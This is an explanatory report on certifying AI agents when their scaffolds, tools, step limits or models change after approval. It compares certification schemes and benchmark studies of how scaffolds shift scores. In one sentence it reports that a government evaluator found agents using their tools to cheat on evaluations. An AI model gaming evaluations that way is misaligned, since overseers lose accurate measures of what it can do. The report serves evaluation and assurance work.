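# Whether AI agent capabilities can be certified when scaffolds and tools change after approval

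## What does a certificate for an AI agent certify?

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Companies use agents to write code, research questions, answer customers and sort paperwork. A buyer may want an independent check of an agent before using it, and that check may end in a certificate. But the people who run agents keep rewording their instructions, connecting new tools and moving to newer models. By June, a certificate issued in January can easily refer to an agent that nobody runs any more, even though the product still has the same name. How much that matters depends on what the certificate covered.

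### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Weights alone only turn an input into an output. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that makes it a working agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into six parts. One converts signals from the outside world, such as a web page or an error message, into a form the model can take in. Another selects the context, everything the model receives on a given call. The control loop determines whether to call the model again or stop. An action interface carries out what the model requests, a store keeps the history and any files, and a layer of checks applies tests, permissions and budgets to the whole system.

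Tools are the outside functions an agent can call, such as web search, a database or a payment system. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold validates the request and then runs or refuses it. As Guo and colleagues put it, "A proposal is not an executed action." Much of what makes an agent safe or unsafe is therefore outside the model's weights.

In a hypothetical example, a recruiter uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent runs on Larch 4.1, a commercial model that the agent's vendor rents from the model's developer. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, contains the job requirements and an instruction to recommend an interview or a rejection, with reasons. The agent has two tools. One is a CV parser that another company runs on its own servers. It converts an uploaded CV into a structured record of jobs,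 dates and qualifications, leaving out the applicant's name, address and photograph. The other tool sends an email to an applicant by application number. Each run is limited to 50 steps, where a step is one call to the model plus any tool call that follows from it. The recruiter must approve each email before the agent can send it.

If twelve applications arrive overnight, the scaffold first assembles the context (system prompt, descriptions of the two tools, twelve application numbers) and calls the model, which responds with a request to parse the first CV. The scaffold passes the file to the parser, adds the resulting record to the context and calls the model again. The model compares the record with the job requirements and drafts a rejection. The scaffold puts the draft in the recruiter's queue and records this in the context, and the model moves on to the second application. Occasionally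 the parser returns gibberish from a badly scanned page, and the model uses another step to try again. The run stops when the model reports that it has finished or when the counter reaches 50 steps, which is more than enough for twelve applications at two or three steps each.

With a limit of 20, the agent would not read the last few applications, even though its weights would be the same. This limit is an inference budget, meaning the steps, tokens, attempts or time an agent may spend on a task. The deployed configuration consists of the weights, scaffold, tools, permissions, inference budget, safeguards and setting of use.

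The sign-off is also part of the configuration, but unlike the rest, it concerns the agent's autonomy rather than its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls a user in the recruiter's position an approver. It treats the degree of human involvement as something developers choose separately from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent can have much less freedom to act than a mediocre one.

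People use the word "agent" for two different things, which causes problems when they try to certify one. Mahran (2026) points out in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that the word can mean the bare model, in which case a new prompt or tool result is just more input, or the whole deployed system, in which case changing any part produces a different system.

### Certificates, tests, licences and declarations

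Standards bodies use "certification" more narrowly than most people do. Their shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Running the screening agent on old applications and counting how often it agrees with experienced recruiters is a test, and it produces a number. Attestation comes later, when somebody reviews the results, concludes that the object meets stated requirements, and issues a statement saying so. That statement is a declaration if the vendor issues it about its own product, and a certification if the issuer is independent of the vendor and has no interest in the product as a user. Electropedia's *first-party attestation* entry advises against the common term "self-certification" because it confuses the two.

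A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. A law can make a certificate a condition of getting a licence, but the certificate alone does not authorise the activity.

Much of the official work on agents so far is testing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates whether models can use tools over many turns to debug software or find security holes, and it has found that agents can use the same tools to cheat on the evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide for evaluators that CAISI opened for comment until March 2026, covers how to run benchmarks well, but neither the guide nor the evaluations produce a certificate.

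A certificate usually involves three kinds of party. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists them as the provider who seeks the assessment, the assessor who carries it out and the customer who relies on the result. For the screening agent, these would be the vendor, a certification body and the recruiter's employer, though an insurer or a regulator might also rely on the certificate. The list omits job applicants, who have a large stake in the outcome. New York City's yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, which the paper mentions, are one attempt to protect them.

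Every certificate also has a scope, which ISO/IEC define as the range or characteristics of the objects it covers. After a certificate is issued, repeated assessments, called surveillance, keep it valid. The issuer can suspend or withdraw it if the object no longer meets the requirements.

Certificates in the AI market differ most in scope. A vendor can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. UL Solutions, a large certifier, offers this certification under *Service Terms* (2026) that exclude any certification of a product, application or output. So a recruiter whose vendor holds the certificate knows from it that the vendor has procedures for managing risk and change, but not how well the agent reads a CV.

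AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to certifying the agent itself. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, accredited auditors assess the controls on an identified agentic system, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests and then issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the tests are quarterly. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that agents from Fieldguide, which makes software for accountants and auditors, gained the certificate in May 2026. In October 2026, the British standards body BSI launched its own schemes, which cover the performance of language models among other things, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026).

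*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, found that the standard did not define "AI agent", so the vendor chose which agent, tools and data flows to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered, since the certificate may not cover the agent they will use. He also objects that a single company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any certified agent that went wrong. This gives them a real incentive to prevent insured losses, but some harms, such as an agent wrongly rejecting an applicant, may never lead to a claim.

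AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, warns against reading too much into certification. A certificate ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria, which does not establish whether the controls work in a particular deployment. AIUC thinks an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish this either.

### Minimum claims and upper-limit claims

A certificate could also include statements about capability. Suppose the screening agent's certificate includes two, with invented figures. The first is that the agent's recommendation matches that of experienced recruiters on at least 90% of 200 past applications. The second is that the agent can identify the applicant from a record without name, address or photograph in at most 1% of cases.

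The statement about matching the recruiters is a minimum claim: the agent can do a task at least this well. The statement about identifying applicants is an upper-limit claim: the agent cannot do something, or not beyond a stated level. A little notation shows how much more the upper limit demands. Write w for the weights, s for everything around them, and p(w, s) for the success rate on some task. If s₀ is the set-up in the test laboratory, the minimum claim is

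p(w, s₀) ≥ m,

which concerns one set-up. An upper-limit claim about the model is

p(w, s) ≤ u for every s that anyone might realistically build,

and no laboratory can try them all.

It is easier to show that an agent can do something than that it cannot. If the agent agrees with the recruiters on 185 of the 200 applications, it has shown that it can. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept such a success as conclusive proof that a capability exists, but they caution that a score on a standard set of questions predicts scores on similar questions from that set, and real work does not come from the set. If the agent fails to identify a single applicant, the prompt or the tools might be at fault, or the testers might have given up too soon. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell when testers have done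 enough elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a benchmark's buffer-overflow bugs, and a new scaffold raised the same model's rate to 71%. In October 2026, Mahran called it a commonplace that tests set only a lower bound on capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

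Changing the scaffold can make either claim false, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the vendor, to save money, cuts every record to its first page. The model no longer sees older jobs, so agreement with the recruiters falls to 80% and the minimum claim is false. The upper-limit claim still holds, probably by a wider margin, because the model sees less that could identify anyone. Suppose instead that the vendor improves the scaffold by letting the agent search the web. The agent can now use "head of logistics at a dairy in Leeds, 2017 to 2021" to find a professional profile with a name on it. This makes the upper-limit claim false, though the minimum claim may well still hold.

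A worse scaffold can make a minimum claim false, so it is reasonable to defend that kind of certificate by saying that the agent has only got better. That defence doesn't work for an upper-limit claim, which a better scaffold can make false. Some changes threaten both kinds of claim. Search results, for example, might also clutter the context and pull the agent's recommendations away from the recruiters'.

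The certifier can instead claim a narrower upper limit, p(w, s₀) ≤ u, which covers only the tested set-up. This claim is much easier to support, but it does not apply once s₀ changes.

Barnett and Thiergart thought the problem might shrink, because developers may train future models specifically to act as agents, and such models could depend less on scaffolds and specialised tools. They called this prediction very uncertain. Even if it holds for prompts and control loops, a model would still need web access to look someone up.

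Neither kind of capability claim covers the recruiter's sign-off. "No email leaves without approval" is a statement about permissions, and it can be true however capable the agent is. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a certifier should also check, for each task, that the agent stays within its authorised limits while completing it, so that permission to summarise messages does not become permission to send them.

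### Six changes after approval

Suppose a certification body approves the screening agent in January, and the certificate includes the two capability claims and the sign-off rule. Six things happen over the following year.

- (A) The vendor rewords the system prompt so that the explanations come out shorter.
- (B) The vendor adds web search as a third tool.
- (C) The recruiter's employer lets the agent send rejections without sign-off.
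- (D) The vendor swaps Larch 4.1 for Larch 4.2.
- (E) The step limit rises from 50 to 500.
- (F) The company behind the CV parser alters it, and the parser starts to leave out jobs that lasted less than six months. Nothing changes on the recruiter's side.

If "agent" means the bare model, only D changes what was certified. If it means the deployed system, A to E all do, and F does too if a service on somebody else's servers counts as part of the system.

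The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect. C might be one line in a settings file. The agent judges CVs as well as it did before, but its mistakes now reach applicants before any human has seen them. E changes a single number. If each application takes three steps, one run can now cover more than 150 people instead of about 16, or the agent can go back over the same twelve repeatedly.

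F is awkward because the people responsible for the agent may not know it has happened. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates that contain a digital fingerprint of every tool, but for a closed-source tool the fingerprint can cover only the public description (name, version and interface). A parser that drops short jobs but keeps its old description would still match its fingerprint. Brecker and colleagues interviewed assessors and engineers in 2022 about older kinds of AI, and they too said they could anticipate changes outside a system only to a limited extent. Brecker and colleagues cite Instacart, the grocery delivery company, whose model for suggesting replacement products fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020 because shoppers had changed their habits.

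Existing schemes and proposals treat such changes differently. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would tie a certificate to one exact combination of agent code, model version and ontology (the formal description of the business domain), and a change to any of the three would void it. AIUC's list of material changes covers each of the six, though the step limit fits only loosely, under autonomy and planning horizon. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one where the assessor can show which parts the change leaves unaffected. Under UL Solutions' terms, the holder must report a material change before deploying it, and UL alone decides what happens to the certificate. The EU's AI Act has its own legal test, "substantial modification".

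Which of the six changes should end the approval? Should the vendor, the recruiter's employer, the certification body or a public authority decide?

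## How much do capabilities change when only the scaffold or tools change?

Three of the six changes to the screening agent (the reworded prompt, the web search tool and the higher step limit) don't change the model weights. To measure the effect of such changes, researchers run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks and compare the scores. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for medical tasks, keeping the model version, serving software, context window, deadline and random seeds the same. Prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules vary together because each scaffold has its own. Most experiments have this design, so they measure the effect of replacing a whole scaffold, a bigger change than an ordinary update.

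The answers run from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Part of the disagreement comes from small samples.

### Experiments with large gaps

GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant can answer only by browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered its predictions, then tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. The baseline scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The second scaffold divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third makes the model write a full plan before it calls any tool.

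On the 86 harder questions, Opus 4.7 got 56% right in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap is the main result, but it excludes runs that crashed. The crashes happened mostly in the two planning scaffolds, when Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the test software could not read. If the crashes count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 22. Neither figure is clearly the right one, because counting the crashes as wrong answers lowers the scaffold's score for a software bug, and excluding them inflates its score if they happened mostly on hard questions.

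Both figures also mix the effect of the control loop with the effect of the tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. With the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools, Gemini scored 75% and 86% on the harder questions, though the intervals around those scores overlap. GPT-5.5's scores with those two scaffolds differed by less than a point on the easier questions.

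Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, report a gap of similar size. Their benchmark consists of long jobs such as building a game or researching a company, which take about 90 tool calls on average. They ran six models on ten of these scenarios in their own scaffold and in the agent kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Own scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
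|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5 percentage points higher in Anthropic's own kit (the paper writes "20.5%", but the relative gain is about 40%). Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, and it should be wide because there were only ten scenarios. Two scenarios going from zero to full marks would account for almost all of Opus's gain.

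A small test on tau-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves customers of a simulated shop, shows more clearly how much scores can vary by chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the benchmark's four scaffolds, on 15 retail tasks with one attempt each. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in the best scaffold and 0.400 in the worst, a difference of four tasks. When they repeated one of the Sonnet runs with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. None of the gaps between best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. The best reason to think some of the effect is real is that the ReAct scaffold came last for all three models.

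### Experiments with small gaps

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (October 2026) found that changing the scaffold had a much smaller effect. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, they slowed down seven applications, each made up of many small services, in a total of 65 ways and asked agents to restore their speed. The score is the share of the lost speed that an agent recovers. They tested three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) in three scaffolds (OpenCode, OpenHands and Claude Code), running each pair three times on each slowdown, for 1,755 runs in all. Averaged over the models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 3.3 points, and none of the differences was significant (smallest p = 0.13). Averaged over the scaffolds, the best model beat the worst by 12.7 points (p = 0.001).

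This is good evidence that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the scaffold didn't matter, because averaging over models can hide opposite effects. Qwen3.7-Max scored 31.8 in OpenCode and 39.4 in Claude Code, and all three of its Claude Code runs beat all three of its OpenCode runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst in Claude Code, at 23.4, and reached 29.8 in OpenHands. A certificate covers one model in one scaffold, so a certifier would care about these differences. But GLM-5.2's scores ranged from 34.8 to 46.6 across three identical OpenCode runs, so some pairings are very noisy.

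DeepSeek (2026) ran its own model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in eight scaffold configurations with the same weights, decoding settings and tasks. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, scores ranged from 65.5% in OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-SWE, with eight attempts per task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they ranged from 84.1% to 90.6%, with three attempts per task. DeepSeek calls this performance robust but gives no confidence intervals. I would not call the spread of nearly nine points on DeepSWE small, because it changes how the model ranks against others. In DeepSeek's comparison, 74.2% put it just ahead of Claude Opus 5, while 65.5% would have put it behind Kimi K3.

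DeepSeek also tested four versions of Claude Code, and their scores differed by only 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench. This may be the most useful comparison for certification, since a vendor is much more likely to update a scaffold than to replace it. But it covers only one product and one model.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little difference between scaffolds. METR, the research organisation that published it, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. It compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by resampling its data. Claude Code came out ahead of the default in 50.7% of resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

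Scaffolds with similar pass rates can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for the same model differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and the interval for every gap except the largest included zero. Yet the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two such scaffolds look equal in a test with a generous token budget, but their pass rates could easily differ under a tight one.

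### The older SWE-bench results

Many claims about scaffolds trace back to 2024 results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Guo and colleagues collected the published scores. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the issues with the SWE-agent scaffold and 38.8% with Agentless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. That 20-point range probably overstates the scaffold's effect, because the lowest score dates from June 2024 and some of the others used the model's October 2024 version. Without the June score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%.

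Later models show a narrower spread on this benchmark, from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in publicly available scaffolds. Scores still vary widely between scaffolds on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.0. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results there in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. These leaderboard entries come from different teams with different prompts and budgets, so the comparison isn't controlled, and teams that enter leaderboards tune their scaffolds heavily.

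Total scores can also hide differences in which tasks an agent solves. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five GPT-4o agents on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all of them. Hao and colleagues attribute the best agent's failure on the 37 issues that only other agents solved to its scaffold. Some of those failures must be due to luck, since the same agent would solve a somewhat different set if it ran again. Even so, an agent could keep its score after a scaffold change but start failing at tasks it used to solve.

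### Why the same weights score differently

The tool interface is part of the explanation. Models sometimes write a tool request in a broken format. One of the tau-bench scaffolds ends the whole attempt when that happens, while the ReAct scaffold lets the attempt continue. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares pairings of models and scaffolds on command-line and professional tasks, found that models start almost all repairs themselves, so the outcome often depends on whether the scaffold returns a failure in a form the model can use.

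Retries and checks can matter just as much, and sometimes the scaffold does the hard part of the job. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues showed this with a benchmark in which agents download trade records from an unreliable server, page by page, remove duplicates and submit the rest. The original scaffold did the retrying, paging and duplicate removal in ordinary code. Seven models submitted identical data, and on the benchmark's published leaderboard a script with no language model in it had scored within a point of the best agents. When the researchers handed those jobs to the models, four of the seven still got perfect scores on a task with duplicates, GPT-4o dropped from 1.0 to 0.4, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped to zero. (They ran each model five times. Llama's zeros came from submitting nothing usable, so they do not show that it handled duplicates badly.)

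Small pieces of a scaffold can also affect an agent's performance. Hao and colleagues noticed that coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submission empty. Adding one check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

The scaffold also selects the context that the model receives. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 logs that Guo and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in a scaffold that gave it a median of 79,000 input tokens per attempt, 66.5% with 213,000, 74.7% with 619,000 and 76.4% with 755,000. The scaffolds differed in other ways, so context may explain only part of the difference in scores.

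A model may also have adapted to a particular scaffold during training. Li and colleagues suggest that this explains Opus 4.5's large gain in Anthropic's kit. The clearest support comes from Thangarajah and colleagues, cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), who found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. DeepSeek attributes its own model's steadiness across scaffolds to the variety of scaffolds and tool formats in its training data. This is plausible, but DeepSeek did not test it by training a second model without that variety.

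However, a model doesn't always score highest in its developer's scaffold, so a certifier can't assume that testing it there shows its best performance. *Finding the Right Fit* found that Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two of three benchmarks, but GPT never got its highest score in Codex. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Opus 4.6 had its lowest score in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI.

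### Changing only a tool or only the budget

Few studies change one part of an agent and keep the rest the same. Zhang, Guan and colleagues did so after noticing that agents often wrote correct code that made nothing faster, because they had misjudged where the application spent its time. They gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a profiling tool, which measures this by running the application under load. The average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, higher than any of the nine ordinary pairings of model and scaffold. This was a single run over the 65 tasks, but the three runs without the tool all scored between 37.9 and 40.2, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

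In one application, the agent without the tool read the code, decided that too many small requests were the problem, and scored zero in two of three runs. When it had the tool, it measured 22.2 seconds on one path through a shared database and 10.8 milliseconds on the alternative, fixed the slow path as well, and scored 88.8. The model could already write the repair but had lacked the information to choose it.

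Giving an agent more tools can lower its score. On two of the seven applications, the agent scored lower with the profiler than without it. DeepSeek's own scaffold has a minimal mode with a single command-line tool and a standard mode with 26 tools. The minimal mode scored higher on both benchmarks, by 2.1 points on DeepSWE and 4.8 on Terminal-Bench, though the two modes differ in more than their tools.

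The cleanest evidence on the inference budget again comes from DeepSeek. Its model has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons before acting. With the scaffold unchanged, increasing the setting from 25 to 100 raised the score from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Each gain is roughly as large as the whole spread between scaffolds. Most of the improvement came before the last increase in effort, which made the agent's runs at least 1.6 times as long but raised scores very little.

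An extra round of feedback can improve an agent's performance more than longer reasoning does. In the main AgencyBench test, which covers 32 scenarios, a simulated user tells the agent which requirements it has failed and why. Allowing two rounds of this feedback instead of one raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 28.1% to 53.1% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 15.6% to 28.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. The extra round gives the agent new information as well as more time, so the gains can't be attributed to a larger budget alone, but a vendor could add such a round without changing the model's weights.

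Sometimes the token budget limits how much of a task an agent can complete, however capable the model is. One task in the trade records benchmark requires the agent to write out 750 rows at about 54 tokens each, or about 40,000 tokens in total. The test allowed reasoning models 12,000 tokens, enough for about 30% of the rows, and other models 6,000, enough for about 15%.

### When the effect is large and when it is small

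Whether the model or the scaffold affects scores more depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.0. That paper used frontier models that were close together on leaderboards. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites the opposite result from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points and twelve models spanned 16.8. Those twelve models were more varied, so their scores would naturally spread further apart. A certifier therefore can't rely on a fixed ratio between the two effects.

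Strong models seem to make up for a poor scaffold on tasks they find easy, but not on harder ones. Starace predicted that the gap between scaffolds would shrink as models improved, but found this only on the easier GAIA questions, where, with crashed runs removed, the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, reports a similar split. Better models varied less between scaffolds when 80% of the marks counted as a pass (a correlation of −0.73), but not when a pass required full marks (+0.16).

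Large effects are most likely when the change gives the agent something it could not otherwise get, such as a measurement, a second attempt or enough room to finish. They are also likely when ordinary code in the scaffold was doing work that the model does badly, or when the model's training tied it to one format. Small effects are most likely when the old and new scaffolds are both competent and general-purpose, the model has seen many such scaffolds in training, and the budget is ample. So the reworded prompt in the screening agent should matter least, and web search could matter a great deal for the claim about identifying applicants. Raising the step limit from 50 to 500 might make no difference for twelve applications, which already fit within 50 steps, but a large difference for a hundred.

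Even a small drop in performance can put an agent below the certification threshold if it only narrowly passed. The screening agent needed 90% agreement with the recruiters and achieved 185 out of 200 (92.5%). In the study that found no significant differences between scaffolds, the largest average difference was 3.3 points. A loss of that size would lower the agent's agreement to 89.2%.

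## Can test results be carried over to a changed agent?

In January, the screening agent passed its test with 185 correct recommendations out of 200. When the vendor changes the agent, the certifier can assume that the January score still holds, predict a new score from data on other agents, or run the test again. Testing again is expensive, so the certifier needs to know how well the other two options work.

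### Rankings carry over better than scores

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured whether models keep their order when they move from one scaffold to another. They call this inter-scaffold reliability, by analogy with checking whether two examiners would rank the same students alike. It is the share of the variation in models' results that would show up again in a different scaffold on the same tasks:

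R = (A + B/n) / (A + B/n + C + D/n)

Here n is the number of tasks, and the other letters are variances. A is how much the models differ overall, B is how much their differences vary from task to task, C is how much a model's standing depends on the scaffold it runs in, and D is the remaining variation, including chance. With invented values of A = 1, B = 1, C = 0.5 and D = 3.3, a test with 50 tasks gives R = 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise R only to 0.67, because extra tasks don't reduce C.

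Hardy and colleagues estimated R for nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The lowest estimate was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), on OnlineMind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The highest was 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947), on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code behind published research. The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the intervals for these two benchmarks do not overlap, so R seems to differ between them.

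Even a high R would not guarantee that a certificate remains valid after a scaffold change, because R concerns only the order of the models. A scaffold that made every model worse by the same amount would leave R unchanged. Hardy and colleagues also estimated the reliability of the scores themselves and found it substantially lower than R on every benchmark.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a similar gap between rankings and scores in data on 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks. To save money, Ndzomga proposed running new agents on a subset of the tasks and predicting their full scores from the results. To test this on an unfamiliar scaffold, Ndzomga left out every agent that used it, chose the tasks and fitted the prediction on the remaining agents, and then predicted the scores of those left out. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the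 correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.92, slightly below the 0.95 for leaving out one agent at a time. But R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions account for, fell from 0.90 to 0.65. On OnlineMind2Web it was negative, so giving every agent the average score would have been more accurate.

Rankings held up well on OnlineMind2Web, despite its having the lowest inter-scaffold reliability of the benchmarks, because Ndzomga's new agents had already attempted some of the tasks in their new scaffold and Ndzomga ranked whole agents rather than models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked whole agents, reliability was at least 0.935 on every benchmark. A partial re-test can therefore be enough to rank a changed agent, but these results don't show that the agent can be ranked without one.

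A buyer choosing between ten agents may need only their ranking, but certifying an agent against a threshold requires its score. If a change to a shared tool lowers all ten agents' scores by five percentage points, their order stays the same, but the screening agent falls from 92.5% to 87.5%, below its 90% minimum. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests to support claims about absolute capability.

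### The same score can hide different failures

An agent's score can stay the same when its scaffold changes, even though it succeeds at different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard with 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks (82.1%) with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 tasks. Since the totals are equal, it must have solved six tasks only with CORE-Agent and six only with OpenCode.

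The scaffold may not explain all 12 disagreements. Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent, and two runs of the same agent would also disagree on some tasks. But the scaffolds failed in different ways across all the models that Nadgir and colleagues tested. CORE-Agent computed or reported the wrong quantity in 14 of its 26 failures. In all 20 of OpenCode's failures, the agent timed out, gave up or could not get the necessary software working. A user is more likely to notice a run that never finishes than a wrong number in a finished report.

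The same could happen with the screening agent. Suppose the January version makes most of its 15 mistakes on people with career breaks, and the June version makes 15 mistakes on people with foreign degrees. Both score 92.5%, but a different group of applicants now loses interviews, and a certificate that gives only the average score would not change.

Model rankings can also change with the scaffold on this benchmark, even though its predecessor had the highest inter-scaffold reliability of the nine. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 solved every task and GPT-5.4 solved 51.3%. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 solved 84.6% and Opus 4.6 solved 82.1%. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode, which may explain part of its improvement.

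### Predicting a score without a new test

If a model and a scaffold each have a track record, it may be possible to predict how they will perform together. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part. The probability of success on a task depends on that sum minus the task's difficulty. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) adds a term for how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold, and fits the resulting formula to public runs on two coding benchmarks.

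Bulut's results are the best evidence for carrying test results over. Among runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability on SWE-bench Verified and 91% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Bulut then predicted the scores of runs left out of the data. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Present in the remaining data | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
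|---|---|---|
| Both model and scaffold | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Only one of them | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 11.7 | 19.6 |

(The SWE-bench figure in the top row covers only pairings that did not appear in the remaining data.)

An average error of four points is impressive, but it is larger than the 2.5 points by which the screening agent passed. The agent's vendor also wrote the scaffold privately, so the scaffold would not appear on any leaderboard, and the middle row is the more realistic guide. Ge and colleagues exclude agents with unfamiliar scaffolds because their method has no ability estimate for those scaffolds.

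A certifier can't solve this problem with a standard correction for each scaffold, because a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent scaffold from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o got 26% with the same scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others.

A scaffold can also change substantially while keeping the same name. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three SWE-bench Verified submissions, all pairing EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Anyone who judged the best submission by the earliest result would have underestimated its score by 23 percentage points.

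### How many tasks a re-test needs

Suppose an agent succeeds about 70% of the time, and a certifier runs the old version on 100 tasks and the new version on 100 other tasks. The standard error measures how far a result typically strays by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a single pass rate p as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.6 points here. For the difference between two independent scores, the squared errors add up:

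√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.065

The difference between two versions' scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so two identical versions would score at least ten points apart roughly one time in eight.

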